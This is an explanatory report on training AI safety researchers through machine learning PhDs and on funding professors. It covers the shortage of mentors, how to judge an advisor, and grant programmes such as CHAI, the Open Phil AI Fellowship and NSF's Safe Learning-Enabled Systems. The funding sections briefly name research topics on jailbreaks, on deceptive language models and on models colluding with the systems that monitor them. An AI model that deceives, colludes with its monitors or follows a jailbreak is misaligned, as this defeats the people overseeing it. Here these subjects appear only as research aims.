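# Training AI Safety Researchers Through Machine Learning PhDs and Funded Professors

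## The shortage of mentors and the case for universities

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because the systems pursue aims that nobody intended or because people misuse them. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety. Many more people want to do this work than senior researchers have time to train.

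One proposed remedy is to train junior researchers at universities. They would take PhDs in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and philanthropic funders would pay professors interested in safety to supervise more students. Junior researchers then have to decide whether the degree is worth several years, and funders have to decide whether the grants would add researchers the field would otherwise lack.

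A PhD student spends most of the degree on original research under an advisor, the professor formally responsible for the student's training. The university plan mainly aims to produce research leads. In a March 2024 post in favour of PhDs, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan define a research lead as someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. A lead can also set a direction for others and supervise their work on it. Leads need research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are promising before spending months on them. Most people in the field do not need to be leads. A research contributor, such as an engineer at an AI company, carries out ideas that someone else chose.

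Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a lead typically takes around five years, so the value of the training depends on a person's timelines, meaning their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone with short timelines puts much of the probability on the next few years.

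### What employers reported

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about who they hire and who they cannot find. MATS pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors for a few months, and it wanted to know how to prepare them better. It chose AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders based on its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and fewer were about policy. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote them up as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

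The shortage they describe perpetuates itself. A senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors well, which limits the field's mentoring capacity, the number of juniors all its seniors together can train well at one time. Even an organisation with money to spend cannot hire juniors freely, because growing too fast would overwhelm its seniors. It therefore hires people who need almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and work alone from the start. Juniors who don't meet that standard miss the jobs that would have taught them to meet it, and few of them become seniors. This last step is inferred from the others, as MATS Research did not track what happened to any juniors.

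More applicants do not help much when mentors are scarce. If the existing mentors can take 200 juniors, a 201st strong candidate either displaces somebody or goes without a mentor, so the field may get slightly better juniors but hardly any more of them.

Scarce supervision makes hiring mistakes especially harmful, so it also affects what evidence employers accept about a candidate. MATS Research found that they trust direct experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague whose judgement they know, above credentials, interviews and even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is a problem for the university plan, because a student could learn a great deal from an advisor whom nobody in AI safety knows and still graduate without the kind of reference that gets people hired. However,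 some employers complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision, and a PhD gives students years to show that they can work independently.

The value of a PhD also depends on which jobs are open. Technical organisations currently strongly prefer people who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda, and Gleave and colleagues themselves say that a good engineering team teaches this faster than a PhD does. At AI companies, building safety measures into products takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually learn over years in industry. The case for a PhD rests instead on the need for research taste, which MATS Research describes as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate. MATS also suggests that producing people who set new agendas may be worth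 more to the field than producing more staff for existing ones. Most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, partly because of automation.

Twenty-three interviews cannot measure how large the shortage is. MATS also has a stake in the answer, since a shortage of mentoring is a reason to fund programmes like its own. Still, the interviewees do the hiring, so they are well placed to explain why they turn juniors away. Not all of them blamed a lack of supervision. Some larger organisations had senior staff with spare capacity to mentor but could not grow because of internal limits on headcount.

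### The argument in four premises

The case for universities is easiest to assess in separate pieces:

1. Mentors are the scarce input. The field has enough willing juniors, and it often has the money to employ them.
2. PhD programmes supply years of mentoring by people who mostly sit outside the safety field, so a student who takes a place does not use up scarce safety mentors.
3. Money can turn more professors towards safety.
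4. Graduates later mentor others.

A junior researcher can act on the first two alone, because university places exist whether or not a safety funder pays for them, but a funder needs all four.

The number of new mentors a field gains each year is roughly the number of current mentors, times the juniors each one trains at once, times the share of those juniors who go on to mentor, divided by the years that training takes. If, for illustration, 100 mentors each train three juniors at once, and a third of those juniors become mentors after five years, the field gains 20 new mentors a year. Under the same assumptions, 50 professors from outside the field would add another 10 a year without taking any of the original mentors' time. But if only one in ten of the professors' students ends up mentoring in AI safety, that gain drops from 10 to 3. In either case, the professors' first students don't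 graduate for five years.

The interviews support premise 1, but one commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues argued that programmes like MATS would not be so popular with mentors if mentoring time were really scarce. The commenter said that MATS seemed to add a batch of good mentors every six months, and that many researchers would gladly give half an hour a week. Another commenter replied that MATS mentoring lasts for a limited time, while a PhD offers several years of it, which is probably what developing research taste takes. The first commenter guessed that many mentors would happily continue after the programme ends, but had no figures on how often they do. If both are right, short-term advice is fairly easy to find and long-term supervision is scarce. This narrower version of premise 1 supports the case for PhDs better than a general shortage would.

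The argument also depends on the shortage of mentors lasting. A student who starts a PhD now will not be training anyone for about five years, and by then many of today's junior researchers will be senior. The section on short timelines covers how automation might change the need for mentors in the meantime.

Premise 2 depends on whether skill in ordinary machine learning research carries over to safety. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that academia's senior researchers may have nothing useful to teach about how to do safety research. The author agreed that this could be a crux and admitted to having assumed "medium-high transfer". Methods such as running proper baselines probably carry over, but students are much less likely to learn which results would matter for safety from an advisor who has never thought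 about it. The next section, on judging a PhD place, tests premise 2 by looking at what students learn and from whom.

The section on funding professors covers premise 3. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on AI safety, thinks that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) is unlikely to speed up by several orders of magnitude unless it draws in many existing academics and their students. He favours recruiting them aggressively. But he expects interest and status to motivate his colleagues, and he predicts that they would drift towards topics useful for making AI more capable as well as safer. He still counts that as progress, given what they publish now. Funders should find this mixed news, because professors who would move for interest or status may not need a grant, and those who do move may not work on what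 the funder intended.

The delay is a problem for premise 4, because graduates have to finish, stay in the field and take on juniors of their own early enough to matter. The section on short timelines discusses how much of the plan would still work if they ran out of time.

### Whether universities or companies will train more researchers

Even if a PhD works well for one student, the plan matters to the field only if universities can train many researchers. Two commenters on the post by Gleave and colleagues disagreed about whether they can. One held that over the next few years academia would be the only system producing high-quality researchers at scale, and called MATS impressive but "tiny". The other offered to bet that AI companies would produce and train many more alignment researchers than academia, but added that this was not a happy prospect.

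The commenter who argued for academia also worried about how many safety PhD students universities could produce each year. Academics willing to supervise these students were leaving for industry, which offers better pay and more computing power.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as training. If a company hires a physicist with a PhD and spends six months teaching her about alignment, both the company and her university could be said to have trained her. One participant in the thread asked whether companies would retrain people who already had a master's degree or a doctorate, or would teach research to people who had neither. Citing what friends had said about Google and DeepMind, the same participant doubted that such companies were a natural place to train researchers from scratch. Others answered that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs, who then get at least some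 research mentorship. One OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree described direct mentoring from a manager and advice from many colleagues, but had published machine learning papers before joining and warned against generalising from an unusual case.

Companies also have the frontier models. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, though Transformer also found company employees who reported having little more access than academics.

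A PhD student at the University of Amsterdam made the opposite forecast in 2023, in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. Public interest in AI risk was rising, and the student reasoned that most people wanting to do safety research would come from academia, because most research happens there, and that new funders would back academic-style research for much the same reason. The student therefore expected academic safety research to grow by more than safety research by nonprofits, independent researchers, or companies, but was less confident about the comparison with companies.

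McAleese's count from 2025 allows a rough check. He listed technical safety organisations with an estimate of full-time staff at each. He did not sort them into universities and companies, but the names make it possible to do so:

| Employer | Full-time technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| University groups | about 130 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 |
| Nonprofits, start-ups, government bodies and others | roughly 400 |

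By these figures, the large companies had not overtaken universities, and most of the field worked for neither. But the figures are rough, because McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that its true number was about 18, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to a group with "safety" in its name. McAleese agreed that the method misses people who divide their time between safety and other work. Companies also employ such people, so correcting the figures could shift the comparison in either direction.

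Even a better headcount would not settle the bet, because it would show where researchers work rather than who trained them. Gleave and colleagues observe that most research leads at industry labs seem to have PhDs. If so, some of the 90 people at the companies were trained by universities, which the companies are supposed to be outdoing. Settling the bet would require career histories showing where each safety researcher learned to do research and who taught them to apply it to safety, and McAleese did not collect these.

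He estimates that the number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year. If that continued, the field would be around 2.6 times as large by the end of a five-year PhD, and it would need about 2.6 times as many mentors to keep today's ratio of seniors to juniors. Neither universities nor companies seem likely to supply that many alone. The claim that only academia can train researchers at scale is too strong, since companies already train some people without doctorates. But the university plan could be worth pursuing even if that claim is false, because Premise 2 requires only that universities add research leads whom nobody else would have trained. Whether they do depends heavily on the advisor.

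## Judging a PhD place by the mentorship it offers

An advisor can greatly shorten the time a student takes to learn which research ideas are worth pursuing, as Gleave and colleagues explain. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, so a student working alone gets feedback on about two ideas a year. An experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising an idea is, so a student who proposes one every week gets feedback every week. Over a five-year PhD, the student could test about 10 ideas by experiment but have some 250 judged by a mentor. The student also hears the reasoning behind each judgement.

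A mentor's forecast is weaker evidence than a result, because the mentor may be wrong. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose each finished project settles whether one idea was good, and count that as one bit, the information in a certain answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If the mentor is right 70% of the time, each judgement gives about 0.12 bits, so 250 judgements give about 30 bits, three times as much as the 10 projects. If the mentor is right only 60% of the time, the 250 judgements give about 7 bits, less than the projects. The calculation ignores everything else a project teaches and assumes the mentor's mistakes are unrelated to one another. A mentor with a consistent blind spot would pass it on to the student, which is one reason to follow the advice of Gleave and colleagues and learn to predict what several good researchers would say,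 including other professors and senior students.

Mentoring also saves less time where experiments are quick. Gleave and colleagues accept that lacking a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, because researchers there get results quickly.

They estimate that most people need at least an hour of mentorship every other week, or about 130 hours over five years. They recommend a PhD only to future research leads and see limited use for it in communications, project management or operations.

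### How much time supervisors give

Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students worldwide, and about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. The share was 61% in the United Kingdom and 60% in Germany, while in India 60% of students got at least an hour. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) puts the share at 48% among the 568 respondents in the United States, only 43 of whom got more than three hours. Cornell (2020), in *PhD Life*, had already reported that 63% of British PhD students saw their supervisor for less than an hour a week, and that 23% would choose a different supervisor if they started again.

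These surveys can't show how many students fall below the minimum of an hour every other week, because they group students who get exactly that much with everyone else who gets less than an hour a week. They also cover many sciences, and machine learning may differ. Still, an applicant who knows nothing else about an advisor should estimate the chance of getting at least an hour a week at about one in two.

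In Nature's survey, 69% of PhD students who met their supervisors for less than an hour were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, against 82% of those who met them for longer. More supervision may make students more satisfied, or students whose work is going well may see more of their supervisors. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of research taste.

### Whether a better advisor produces better researchers

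Successful advisors tend to have successful students, but they also get to choose the most promising ones. To separate the effect of mentorship from that of selection, researchers need to study students whose advisors changed for reasons unrelated to the students.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, found such a case in Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed about 18% of the country's mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost none. Waldinger followed 690 students who took mathematics PhDs at 33 departments between 1923 and 1938, and compared how results changed where the dismissals had lowered the quality of the faculty with how they changed elsewhere. He measured quality by how often other researchers cited the professors' work. The table gives the effect of raising it by one standard deviation,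 roughly the gap between an average department and a clearly good one:

| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of a better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large. Waldinger told Times Higher Education that he had ruled out the simpler explanation that each remaining professor had too many students. His result is therefore evidence about the quality of professors, not hours of contact. It concerns whole departments rather than individual advisors.

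*Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) studied individual advisors in physics at the University of Tokyo. When an advisor there retires, moves or dies, the students usually stay and continue under someone else. If advisors vary in quality, students' progress should become more uneven in the groups that switch, and the extra unevenness gives a lower bound on how much advisors vary. Kikuchi and Nakajima calculated that an advisor one standard deviation better adds at least 0.64 first-author papers in top journals per doctoral student, when the average student had 0.39. The estimates are imprecise, but they bear more directly on an applicant's choice than Waldinger's do, because they measure how much advisors improve their students' research, whatever the advisors' own reputations.

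Reputation seems to be a weaker guide. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) linked about 8,000 economics PhDs from eight elite American universities to their advisors and found that students of prolific advisors published more. But when a university employed more prolific advisors, its students' average output rose much less than that pattern would predict. This suggests that students of prolific advisors publish more partly because these advisors attract students who would have done well anyway.

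Famous advisors also tend to have large groups. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) traced careers in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and counted students as surviving in academia if they later trained at least one student. This is close to what the university plan needs, since it depends on graduates becoming mentors. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives survival rates for physics in 1990 of 61% for students from small groups and 33% for those from large ones. Students of more productive mentors also survived less often. Survivors from large groups went on to have more citations and more students of their own. However, Xing and colleagues would count someone who left to lead a team at an AI company as a dropout, so the figures probably overstate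 the risk of a large group for a safety researcher.

### Common faults of PhDs

Many advisors are absent. In a comment on the post by Gleave and colleagues, someone with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience said most advisors were too stressed to spend much time training anyone. Gleave replied to a similar complaint that students also get help from labmates, postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD), classes and peer review. Gleave is partly right. Kikuchi and Nakajima found that students learned more from their own advisor than from professors in other groups, but a good postdoc in the same group could provide much of the help an advisor didn't. Applicants should find out who that postdoc would be, because programmes often fail to step in. In a survey by the Council of Graduate Schools (2026), 43.6% of doctoral students in science and engineering either didn't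 know where to seek support when they got off track or didn't feel adequately supported.

Some advisors are present but teach bad habits. Another commenter called this the most important objection to PhDs, saying that many of them teach poor methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job prepares people better for research than a PhD under an advisor who lacks integrity. Gleave agreed that such groups exist and that applicants should avoid them no matter what, but did not agree that the degree is otherwise worthless. Even a mediocre PhD teaches people to repeat an experiment with different random starting points and to report how uncertain the result is, which safety researchers without such training often fail to do. Gleave had seen most students of flawed advisors turn out fine, but conceded that admissions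 may have selected people who would have done well anyway. Applicants with several options therefore have no reason to risk choosing a flawed advisor.

PhD studies put students' mental health at risk, though surveys may exaggerate how much. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) used prescription records for every PhD student in Sweden. Before their PhDs, these students took psychiatric medication at about the same rate as similar people with master's degrees, but their use rose during the PhD. The University of Gothenburg's *Sharp increase in psychiatric medication among PhD students* attributes the rise to PhD study itself. Women, older students and people with a history of mental illness were at higher risk. A second Swedish team also found harm, but less than earlier surveys had implied (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024, *PhD studies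 hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*).

Gleave and colleagues answer that much of the strain comes from doing open-ended research, and that independent researchers may fare as badly as PhD students. We can't test this with the Swedish comparison between PhD students and master's graduates. Gleave and colleagues still advise people at high risk to choose an advisor with special care and to seriously consider a more structured job.

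A PhD may also have nothing to do with safety, in which case students get little practice at judging which results would matter for safety. Gleave and colleagues suggest getting this practice through safety conferences, internships and reading groups. They also suggest writing up the best ideas as one- or two-page proposals, then asking safety researchers whether the work would help and other machine learning researchers whether it is feasible. This is much easier to organise with an advisor who cares about safety than alone, and the student can then do useful safety research during the degree instead of waiting until afterwards.

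### Access to models and computing power

Academics cannot train frontier models, and they usually cannot inspect the internal workings of companies' closed models. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a PhD on AI safety in Germany, describes regularly giving up on experiments for lack of computing power.

How much this matters depends on the topic. The same author, when asked in the comments, called it only "a medium-sized deal". Academics can run company models and do a little extra training on them fairly cheaply, and they can do good interpretability research on small models. Designing benchmarks, attacking models to find their weaknesses and doing theoretical work also need relatively little computing power. But if an idea works only at large scale, someone at a company has to like it enough to try it.

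Bhalgat (2025), in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, makes a similar distinction after four years as a PhD student at Oxford. He adds that a new large model can make a thesis topic obsolete before the student graduates, and he recommends questions that will stay relevant, such as how to evaluate models. Someone mainly interested in training methods for the largest models should probably look for a company job instead.

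Companies restrict their researchers in other ways. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers before publication, mostly for how they would make the company look. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

### The alternatives

A PhD competes with three other ways of learning research:

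| | PhD | MATS | Company research job | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 3–7 years, depending on the country | 12 weeks, usually with a 6–12 month extension | Open-ended | As long as the money lasts |
| **Mentor time** | Under an hour a week for about half of students | Often a weekly meeting | Usually frequent contact with a manager | None by default |
| **Freedom** | High, unless a grant fixes the topic | Fellow and mentor choose the project together | Often low | Complete |
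| **Pay** | About a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Highest | Uncertain grants |
| **Models and computing** | Little computing power, no inside access to closed models | Up to $16,000 of computing a month | Best, but varies within companies | Whatever the researcher can pay for |

The stipend and computing budget are those MATS offers technical fellows for January to April 2027. MATS is a more serious rival to a PhD than its 12 weeks suggest, because it now extends more than 80% of its fellowships, with continued mentorship and funding. The commenter who guessed that many mentors would happily continue after the programme seems to have been right. A fellow who met a mentor weekly for 12 weeks and a full year's extension would have about 64 meetings. A PhD student who met an advisor every other week would need two and a half years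 to have as many, but would then have another two and a half years left.

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. This is weak evidence of how much they learned there, because the programme selects people who already want such work, and Transformer found it nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

People disagree more about company jobs. One commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues thought five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. Gleave and colleagues doubt that such jobs produce research leads, because managers often choose the topics and engineers get little practice choosing their own. Nobody in the exchange had data. An applicant with a company offer should ask whether the team lets junior staff propose projects, and how many of those staff have gone on to lead one.

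Independent research looks weakest for most beginners. It offers freedom without a mentor, and a PhD offers nearly as much freedom with steadier funding.

Applicants can also combine these routes. A fellowship or a year or two of engineering lets people find out whether they like research, and can provide the strong references needed for PhD admission. It may also let them work more independently from the start of the degree. Gleave and colleagues advise exploring several routes at once, since the best place on one route is usually much better than a typical place on another. They would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

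### Applying, and choosing between offers

An applicant does not need to settle all this before applying. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, argues in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) that junior researchers without firm plans should apply even if they are unsure they want a PhD. He estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work, plus fees of around $80 per application. Courses start the following autumn, so successful applicants have months to consider other options and can still decline the place, or leave later, while anyone who doesn't apply has to wait another year. He advises against accepting a place without funding, and thinks people who have tried research and disliked it have less reason to apply.

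Getting references is the slowest part of applying. One reader, citing a chatbot's estimate, worried that even a single application would take around 40 to 60 hours. Others thought this far too high, and one had applied in two weeks and received an offer. They recommended giving referees notes on specific pieces of work, or even a rough draft of the letter. Most of the effort goes into the first application, so further ones take little extra work, although one commenter had done well by tailoring each application closely. Many deadlines fall in the first half of December, so it makes sense to ask referees by early autumn.

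Once offers arrive, the applicant should question the advisor:

1. How often do you meet each student alone, and for how long? How many students do you have, and how many more will you take?
2. Which safety question would you like a student to work on, and why does it matter?
3. Does the grant that would pay me fix my topic? When did a student last pursue an idea you disliked?
4. What computing power could I use in my first year?
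5. Do you plan to take a sabbatical or go to a company? The University of Washington tells its own computer science students to ask this.

Current students can check the answers, preferably in private:

1. How many hours did you spend alone with your advisor last month?
2. Which idea did your advisor talk you out of, and what was the reason?
3. What happened the last time somebody could not reproduce one of the group's results?
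4. Who left without finishing, and how can I reach them?

The question about a rejected idea is the most revealing, because the answer shows whether the advisor is making the weekly judgements that justify the degree. A student who can't remember one may have an advisor who approves everything or barely listens. People who have left are also worth contacting, since they can speak more freely. In Nature's survey, students blamed their supervisor in around four in ten bullying cases, and only 28% of those students felt able to report it without fear of reprisal. Other bad signs are an advisor who misses appointments, a group that cares only about the number of papers, and a city with no other safety researchers.

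Suppose an applicant has two offers. A famous professor with 25 students meets each of them for half an hour a month and has no interest in safety. A junior professor with four students offers each an hour a week and already works on safety. Over five years, the student would get about 30 hours with the famous professor and 250 with the junior one. The minimum is 130. Waldinger's results are a reason to choose the famous professor if the rest of the department is also stronger. But the famous professor's successful graduates may have been exceptional when they arrived, and a student who rarely hears the professor's judgement can't learn much from it. Safety employers are also more likely to trust a reference from the junior professor.

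The applicant should take the junior professor's offer if the students confirm the weekly hour and the research is careful. The famous professor's group would be better only if a strong postdoc there promised regular time and students could choose their own topics. Even then, the applicant would need safety mentors elsewhere. The main risks with the junior professor are a short track record and a possible move to industry, so before accepting, the applicant should ask which other professor in the department would take over if the junior professor left.

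## Funding professors to take on more safety students

A funder can pay for more students under a professor who already works on safety, pay an established professor to take up the subject, or help a new safety professor start a research group. Professors already in safety have few spare hours, established professors are often reluctant to change topic, and a new professor needs a university willing to hire them. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has tried all three.

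### More students for professors already in safety

Funding adds student places almost immediately, but it does not give professors more time. For example, a professor who can spare eight hours a week for individual meetings could see eight students for an hour every week, or at most 16 for an hour every other week, the minimum that Gleave and colleagues recommend. The field is also short of these hours, whereas the case for universities relied on mentors from outside safety.

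Funders can buy some mentoring time indirectly. A postdoc can supervise students day to day. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) lists an engineering postdoc at $71,233 a year and a PhD student at $50,588, both before overhead. At those rates, hiring one postdoc for every three students would raise the cost per student by 47%, though the postdoc would also do research. A funder can also pay for someone else to teach a professor's course. If the course took six hours a week, that would free time for six more weekly meetings, provided the department agreed and the professor did not spend the time on something else. Engineers help students directly by taking on some of their programming. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to hire engineers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, after professors and students there suggested that more engineering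 support would speed up their research.

CHAI is the clearest example of a funder building up an existing safety professor's group. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave it $5,555,550 over five years to launch under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The funder renewed this with $11,955,246 over five more years, partly to train more students, and also made a $200,000 grant for research by graduate students and postdocs.

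The launch grant probably funded work that would not have happened without it. Russell had already committed most of his other funding and did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. But Russell was already working on safety and had some money for students, so the grant probably made more difference to whether the centre existed than to whether he took on its first few students.

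By April 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 PhD students, according to Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*. That report and its successor, Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, name ten people who had recently finished a PhD or postdoc there:

| Next job | People |
|---|---|
| Professor (MIT, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon) | 3 |
| Postdoc | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Self-driving car company | 1 |
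| FAR.AI | 1 |

The person at FAR.AI was its founder, Gleave, so four of the ten went straight into jobs where they could supervise others. This gives some support to the idea that graduates become mentors. But Berkeley attracts exceptional students, and some of them would have become professors without CHAI.

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid PhD students directly, committing about $7.5 million to more than 30 of them from 2019 to 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) reports 397 applicants for a class of four. But the fellowship does not seem to have created many PhD places. All 11 fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) already had one. Eight were enrolled, including Gleave in his fifth year, and three were about to start. Such a fellowship can free students from a grant that fixes their topic. Their advisors might also use the money saved to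 fund another student, but that student need not work on safety.

### Persuading established professors to change topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for research on chosen topics, and found that getting them to change direction even slightly took a lot of money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation cost an extra $1 million a year. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gives the example of roughly this kind of change as a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same animal and approach.

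Scientists also cared much more about how close a topic was to their previous work than about how much money was offered, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). ACSH reports that many who did switch topics returned to their main interests when the award ended.

Professors who move into safety may be worse mentors for a while. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work. These professors would probably also be worse at judging other people's ideas, so their students would learn less from each meeting.

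Changing topics may be easier in machine learning. A biologist may need new animals and equipment, while a professor who studies attacks on image classifiers can study attacks on chatbots with many of the same methods. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than repay the grants' extra cost. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy reports that it has seen many researchers switch into safety and do useful work. It invited people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply, and asked for only 300 words at first.

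Funders should therefore look for professors whose work is already close to safety. FAR.AI seems to be doing this with $12 million from Open Philanthropy to regrant to academics and independent researchers. Its *Grantmaking* page lists academic projects on automated attacks against language models and on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Such projects should suit people trained in computer security. But FAR.AI has little capacity to evaluate proposals, so it considers only researchers whom trusted experts nominate. It is therefore likely to miss professors whom nobody in safety knows yet, and the university plan depends on reaching them.

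Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, awards grants through open calls. In 2026 it offered up to $5 million or more for research on controlling risks from frontier AI, and $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026) describes university staff presenting these calls to faculty, which takes the foundation little effort and reaches people outside the safety field. Ohio State professors had already won $500,000 from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety, and over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for work on topics such as language models colluding with the systems meant to monitor them.

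### New safety professors

New professors increase the total hours available to the field, and they have less of an established research programme to give up. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, which had a budget of roughly $40 million over five months and offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million, included start-up packages for new academic labs. New faculty and people still on the job market could apply.

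A funder can pay for the lab, but a department has to make the job offer. If the department would have hired the same person and paid for the lab itself, the grant mainly saves the university money. The grant matters more when it leads a department to choose a safety researcher, or a candidate to choose a university over a company. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they might go into industry instead, so that it could offer them funding before they decided. New professors need years to build a research group and train students to graduation, so funding them is the slowest option.

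Paying for PhD students can produce new safety professors. Besides the three in the table, CHAI alumnus Jaime Fernández Fisac became an assistant professor at Princeton in 2021.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

The largest public attempt to draw American professors into AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) budgeted $20 million over two years for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

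NSF announced 11 projects for $10.9 million in the first round. Sorted by their titles and summaries, they cover:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles or power grids | 4 |
| General learning methods | 3 |
| Autonomous systems of no particular kind | 2 |
| Generative models | 2 |

One of the four projects in the top row has a general summary, but Mallon (2023) reports in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that its leaders planned to test their work on a four-legged robot. Some of this research may help with advanced AI. For example, methods for noticing unfamiliar inputs could be useful in many systems. Still, a funder mainly worried about systems like ChatGPT would have found only two projects that were clearly about such systems.

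The call was broad enough to attract others. It mentioned systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about, and it welcomed work on inspecting the internal logic of models. But applicants had to define safety precisely and show rigorously that a whole system met that definition. Researchers who prove properties of control systems already work this way. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that most of the investigators came from control theory, formal methods (proving properties of software mathematically) or the study of computer-controlled physical systems.

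NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. That excluded much of the work on jailbreaks, and many of the security researchers who would have had to change their research least. The awards were also small. The largest came to $375,000 a year, well below the extra $1 million estimated in Myers's draft for a small change of direction. Estimates from medical research may not apply to computer science, but they fit the outcome, since the programme mostly attracted people who already worked on safety as they defined it.

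The second round seems to have continued in the same direction, though NSF does not appear to have published a total for it. One award, which Vamvoudakis describes in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, runs at Georgia Tech from October 2024 to September 2027 and uses control theory and formal methods. Alur and colleagues invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to their February 2025 workshop to broaden the discussion, and one of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents.

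NSF has since archived the programme. Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology* describes a later federal programme, a 2024 pilot in which NSF and the Department of Energy funded research on safe and trustworthy AI. But universities now report cuts to federal research funding in general, and private funding for safety research is larger. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, over seven times what NSF had planned to spend in two years.

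### How many mentors $20 million buys

A student-year is one year of funding for one PhD student, covering stipend, tuition and university overhead. At a round $100,000 each, $20 million buys at most 200 student-years, or 40 five-year PhDs.

Real prices vary widely. MIT charged a professor about $88,000 for a student working off campus for a full year at 2025 rates, and at that price the money would fund 45 PhDs. The price includes only a 10% fee for overhead, the share of a grant that goes to buildings, equipment and administration (MIT, 2026). If overhead instead added an illustrative 60% to the stipend, the price would rise to about $111,000 and the money would fund 36 PhDs. At UAB, with the budget of $50,588, the money would fund 79 PhDs before overhead.

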